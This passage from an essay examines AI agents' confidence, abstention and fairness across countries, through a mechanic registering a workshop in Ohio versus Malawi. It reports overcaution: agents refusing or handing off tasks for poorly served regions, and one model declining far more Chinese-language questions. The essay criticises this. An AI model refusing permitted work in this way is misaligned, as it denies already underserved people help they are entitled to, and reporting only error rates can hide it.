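Better confidence estimates keep the mechanic from making a wrong payment, but the agent still won't know the correct fee. Further training can add some local knowledge. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1-8B on questions made from the same kinds of map data they had used to test knowledge of cities. The training made correct answers more likely and false ones less likely. It also varied how far the model could move from its original behaviour, depending on whether a question was about a place's existence, its relation to other places or an attribute such as a road's length.

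The new training raised accuracy from 35% to 49% on a version of Wang and colleagues' test that let models answer "Cannot Determine". Ordinary training on correct answers produced no gain, and the best standard version of the same method reached 37%. The new training also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam, from 69.2% to 63.8%. That is a large loss for a general-purpose agent, although Wang and colleagues describe the model's general abilities as maintained. An accuracy of 49% is also far too low for an agent to act without a check.

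Training on successful steps through websites has also made agents modestly more successful, but it teaches them more about using a site than about local fees, which change too often for training to keep up. A current, machine-readable fee list on the registry's own website would help every agent that can reach it. If the list reduced the cost of looking up the right fee to 0.5, registering the workshop would be worth 19.5 even for an agent whose memory is right only 40% of the time. That is more than the 18 that an agent with 99% accuracy gains by acting from memory.

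Publishing such lists would therefore help the mechanic more than any of the calibration methods. But it would be slow, because thousands of offices would have to keep their lists current. Min and colleagues suggest counting how often names appear in training text, to find the rarely mentioned ones and collect data about them. The same counts could help decide which offices to start with.

### Objections to regional caution

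An agent that acts on its own in Ohio but tells people in Malawi to call the registry gives worse service to people technology already serves poorly. If the registry doesn't answer, they get no help. Developers may also find it cheaper to make an agent cautious about a country than to improve its performance there, and the agent's low error rate would make this choice look responsible.

Giving the agent equal freedom everywhere would expose a mechanic in Malawi to far more wrong payments than a customer in Ohio. A fairer standard would set the same limit on errors everywhere and require developers to report, for each country, how many tasks the agent completes, gets wrong and hands over to a person. A developer who reported only errors could hide the agent's refusal to serve Malawi. Extra searches and paid local help would let the agent finish more tasks there within the same limit.

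An agent's caution should depend on the place a task is about, not on who is asking. A Malawian registering a company in Ohio should get the same help as an American doing so. Regional caution is also hard to defend when it does not match what the model knows, as when Claude Opus 4.7 declined far more questions in Chinese than its predecessor had.

Better ways of deciding when a model should abstain can make service more equal across languages. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) scored models on whether they answered questions they would get right and abstained on the rest. Methods designed for English did up to 20.5% worse in languages with little training text. The researchers then had the model criticize its own answer in three related languages before deciding whether to abstain. This improved results in the less-resourced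 languages by up to 9.2% over the best earlier methods and made scores more even across languages. A gap remained: on one exam, GPT-4 scored 78.5% in well-resourced languages and 67.8% in the others.

Abstention is meant to manage gaps in accuracy between groups, but Jones and colleagues (2021), cited by Grimbly, found that it can also widen them. Suppose an agent answers 100 questions about each of two countries and gets 90 right for one and 60 for the other. With a single confidence cut-off, it answers 80 questions about the better-covered country and gets 78 right (97.5%). For the other country, its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so it answers 50 and gets 30 right (still 60%). Overall accuracy rises from 75% to 83%, but the gap between the countries grows from 30 points to 37.5.

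A separate cut-off for each country could hold both to the same error rate, but the agent would then answer few or no questions about the second country. This would replace unequal error rates with unequal numbers of answers. Similarly, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that, at a common error rate, models could answer more questions in English than in other languages. Only higher accuracy or a better ranking of answers can reduce both inequalities at once.

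A country is also only a rough guide to how well a model knows a particular fact. Claude Opus 5, for example, did far better on African culture than on African statistics. An agent that trusted everything it knew about the United States and nothing it knew about Malawi would check the name of Malawi's capital unnecessarily and could pay an outdated fee in a small Ohio county.

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) shows that a group average can hide differences in reliability within the group. For computer-security answers with 70–80% confidence, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, which looks well calibrated. But accuracy was 50.0% when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, and 90.6% for the rest. Adding groups based on the reasoning reduced the squared error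 of the confidence scores by 4.5–15.0% compared with using topic groups alone. The experiment covered one small model, Qwen3-8B, on four general tests, none of which compares countries.

An agent could set its confidence for each fact in a similar way. For the mechanic's fee, it could consider which level of government sets the fee, how often the office's name appears in training text, how many independent pages give the figure and how recent the newest one is. The country would then matter mostly when the agent had little other evidence. Developers would still have to test the agent's confidence country by country, because it can be accurate on average and still be wrong for some countries.
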